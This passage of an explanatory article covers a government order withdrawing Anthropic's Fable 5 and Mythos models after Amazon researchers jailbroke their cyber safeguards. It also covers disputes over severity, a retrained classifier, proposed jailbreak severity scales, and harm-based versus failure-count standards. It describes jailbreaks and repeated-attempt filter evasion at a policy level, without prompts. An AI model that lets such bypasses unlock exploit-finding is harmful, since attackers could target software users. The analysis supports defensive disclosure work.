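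The government also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An Anthropic source, however, told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official said talks had been going on for hours by then.

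Several points weaken the government's case. Anthropic had told officials about the release several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that the officials did not object. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Anthropic had also published its warning about jailbreaks on launch day, so finding one shouldn't have been a surprise.

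The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the department had previously advised that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

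### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't have got from other models. It tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said in its first statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

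If that is right, blocking the researchers would have changed very little, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the model had done what defenders need AI models to do. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

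The two sides disagreed about what the bypass made possible, which is a checkable fact. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, says it gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. Many tools can rediscover known flaws, but a model that reliably finds unknown ones in important software would be valuable to any intelligence service. Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still described the severity as contested.

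Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, but it doesn't show what the technique would have produced on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A sceptical official could reply that nobody outside the company had published a serious attempt to find one.

Anthropic argued that no developer can resist every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The premise is well supported. CNAS reports that in April the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the model stayed on sale. But an official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The government was therefore applying its standard only to the most capable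 models. In June that meant one company, but the standard would apply to others as their models caught up. On the day of the partial reprieve, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### The repair

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

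Someone who keeps trying can still get past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). They would also be blocked about 99 times, which account monitoring could detect.

The government lifted its controls from a model whose filters could still miss the same technique. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. That is a judgment about how much risk remained, which is a much more practical test than whether anyone could still get past the filter. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were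 extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why a single bypass justified a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic later changed the rule to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. The filters still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers usually have to rely on because they lack the source code. When Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, one of the 11 possible breaks it reported was the model finding and patching a flaw, which the new policy allows. In June, Anthropic might have counted the same exchange as a filter failure. The number of bypasses depends partly on what the developer prohibits, so it is a poor measure of danger by itself.

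### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the episode, Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores. Here is how they apply to Amazon's bypass:

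| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Several flaws, one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Unclear, since most of an attack would remain to be done |
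| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | Fairly high, as Amazon reported it two days after launch |

Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so on Anthropic's evidence the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal rates CJS-0, the lowest level. If the government could show that the method found flaws other models miss, the capability gain score would rise and the other three scores would count. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about capability gain, the first row of the table.

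Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, and illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example rated CJS-4, at the other end of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

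A moving baseline makes sense, but it includes other companies' models, which also leak. If each developer excuses its own leaks by pointing to its rivals', every jailbreak can rate zero while attackers get steadily more help from all of them. Anthropic avoids this problem in the Amazon case if, as it says, the other models needed no bypass. A sound scale would always limit the baseline to what other models provide with their safeguards working and what people can get from open-weight models.

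Adding the scores can also rank a jailbreak that helps attackers slightly with everything above one that produces a devastating exploit. If every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the first could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 if it is well known, while the second could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 if it is secret and difficult to use. To address this, Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors may raise it, for instance when a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, but may never lower it.

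Four days before Anthropic proposed its criteria, CNAS proposed a different set: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can get the method). The main addition is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a long autonomous task. This criterion would have drawn attention to the British institute's jailbreak, which already worked on multi-step tasks and may have been more worrying than Amazon's. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and match the response to the risk. The response could be a patch, limiting access to verified users or withdrawing the model.

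An outside assessor matters because, under Anthropic's plan, a developer promises immediate action on the most severe jailbreaks only after someone has confirmed their severity. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outside testers complain that laboratories dispute the severity of what they report and decide alone how quickly to fix it. They praise Anthropic's new reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks, which doesn't pay researchers but lets them report the same method to other companies and publish their findings after agreeing on timing.

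On November 22, 2026, Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, but the company had already begun using it. Its September safety document for Fable 5.1 lists the four criteria and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That finding covers only the top level, and the document doesn't assign a level to the partial breaks that Trajectory Labs achieved.

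### Counting failures or measuring harm

An absolute standard judges a safeguard by whether it ever fails in a way that matters. A relative standard judges it by how much harm its failures add to what attackers could do anyway. The two can rank the same filters in opposite order, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers send 10,000 requests to each of two services:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
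|---|---|---|
| Requests that get through | 100 | 1 |
| Harm added by each | $0, because a free model gives the same answer | $20 million |
| Total added harm | $0 | $20 million |

Both filters fail the absolute standard, and A has a hundred times as many leaks as B, but only B fails the relative standard.

The absolute standard does have advantages, however. A regulator can apply it without knowing how much each leak matters, which is usually the hardest number to get and the easiest for a company to dispute. It also suits cases where a single failure could be catastrophic. But if any reported bypass can take a model off the market, developers have a reason to look for bypasses in their competitors' models rather than their own. The absolute standard also ignores the harm done by the withdrawal, including to the hospitals that lost a tool overnight.

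Three kinds of evidence would have settled most of the argument in June without anyone having to publish the method. An independent laboratory could have used Amazon's method on targets that only Mythos can crack, and run weaker models on the same targets. Anthropic could have searched its logs for other people using the method and published how many it found. The government could have estimated how soon attackers would get the same abilities from an open-weight model.

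The relative standard is better for cyberattacks, because researchers can safely test exploits on isolated computers. It is harder to apply to biology, because researchers can't let someone build a weapon to find out how much a leaked answer helps. A developer that can't measure the added harm from biological leaks has a stronger reason to treat any broad bypass as an emergency. Anthropic's severity scale and new reporting programme cover only cybersecurity.
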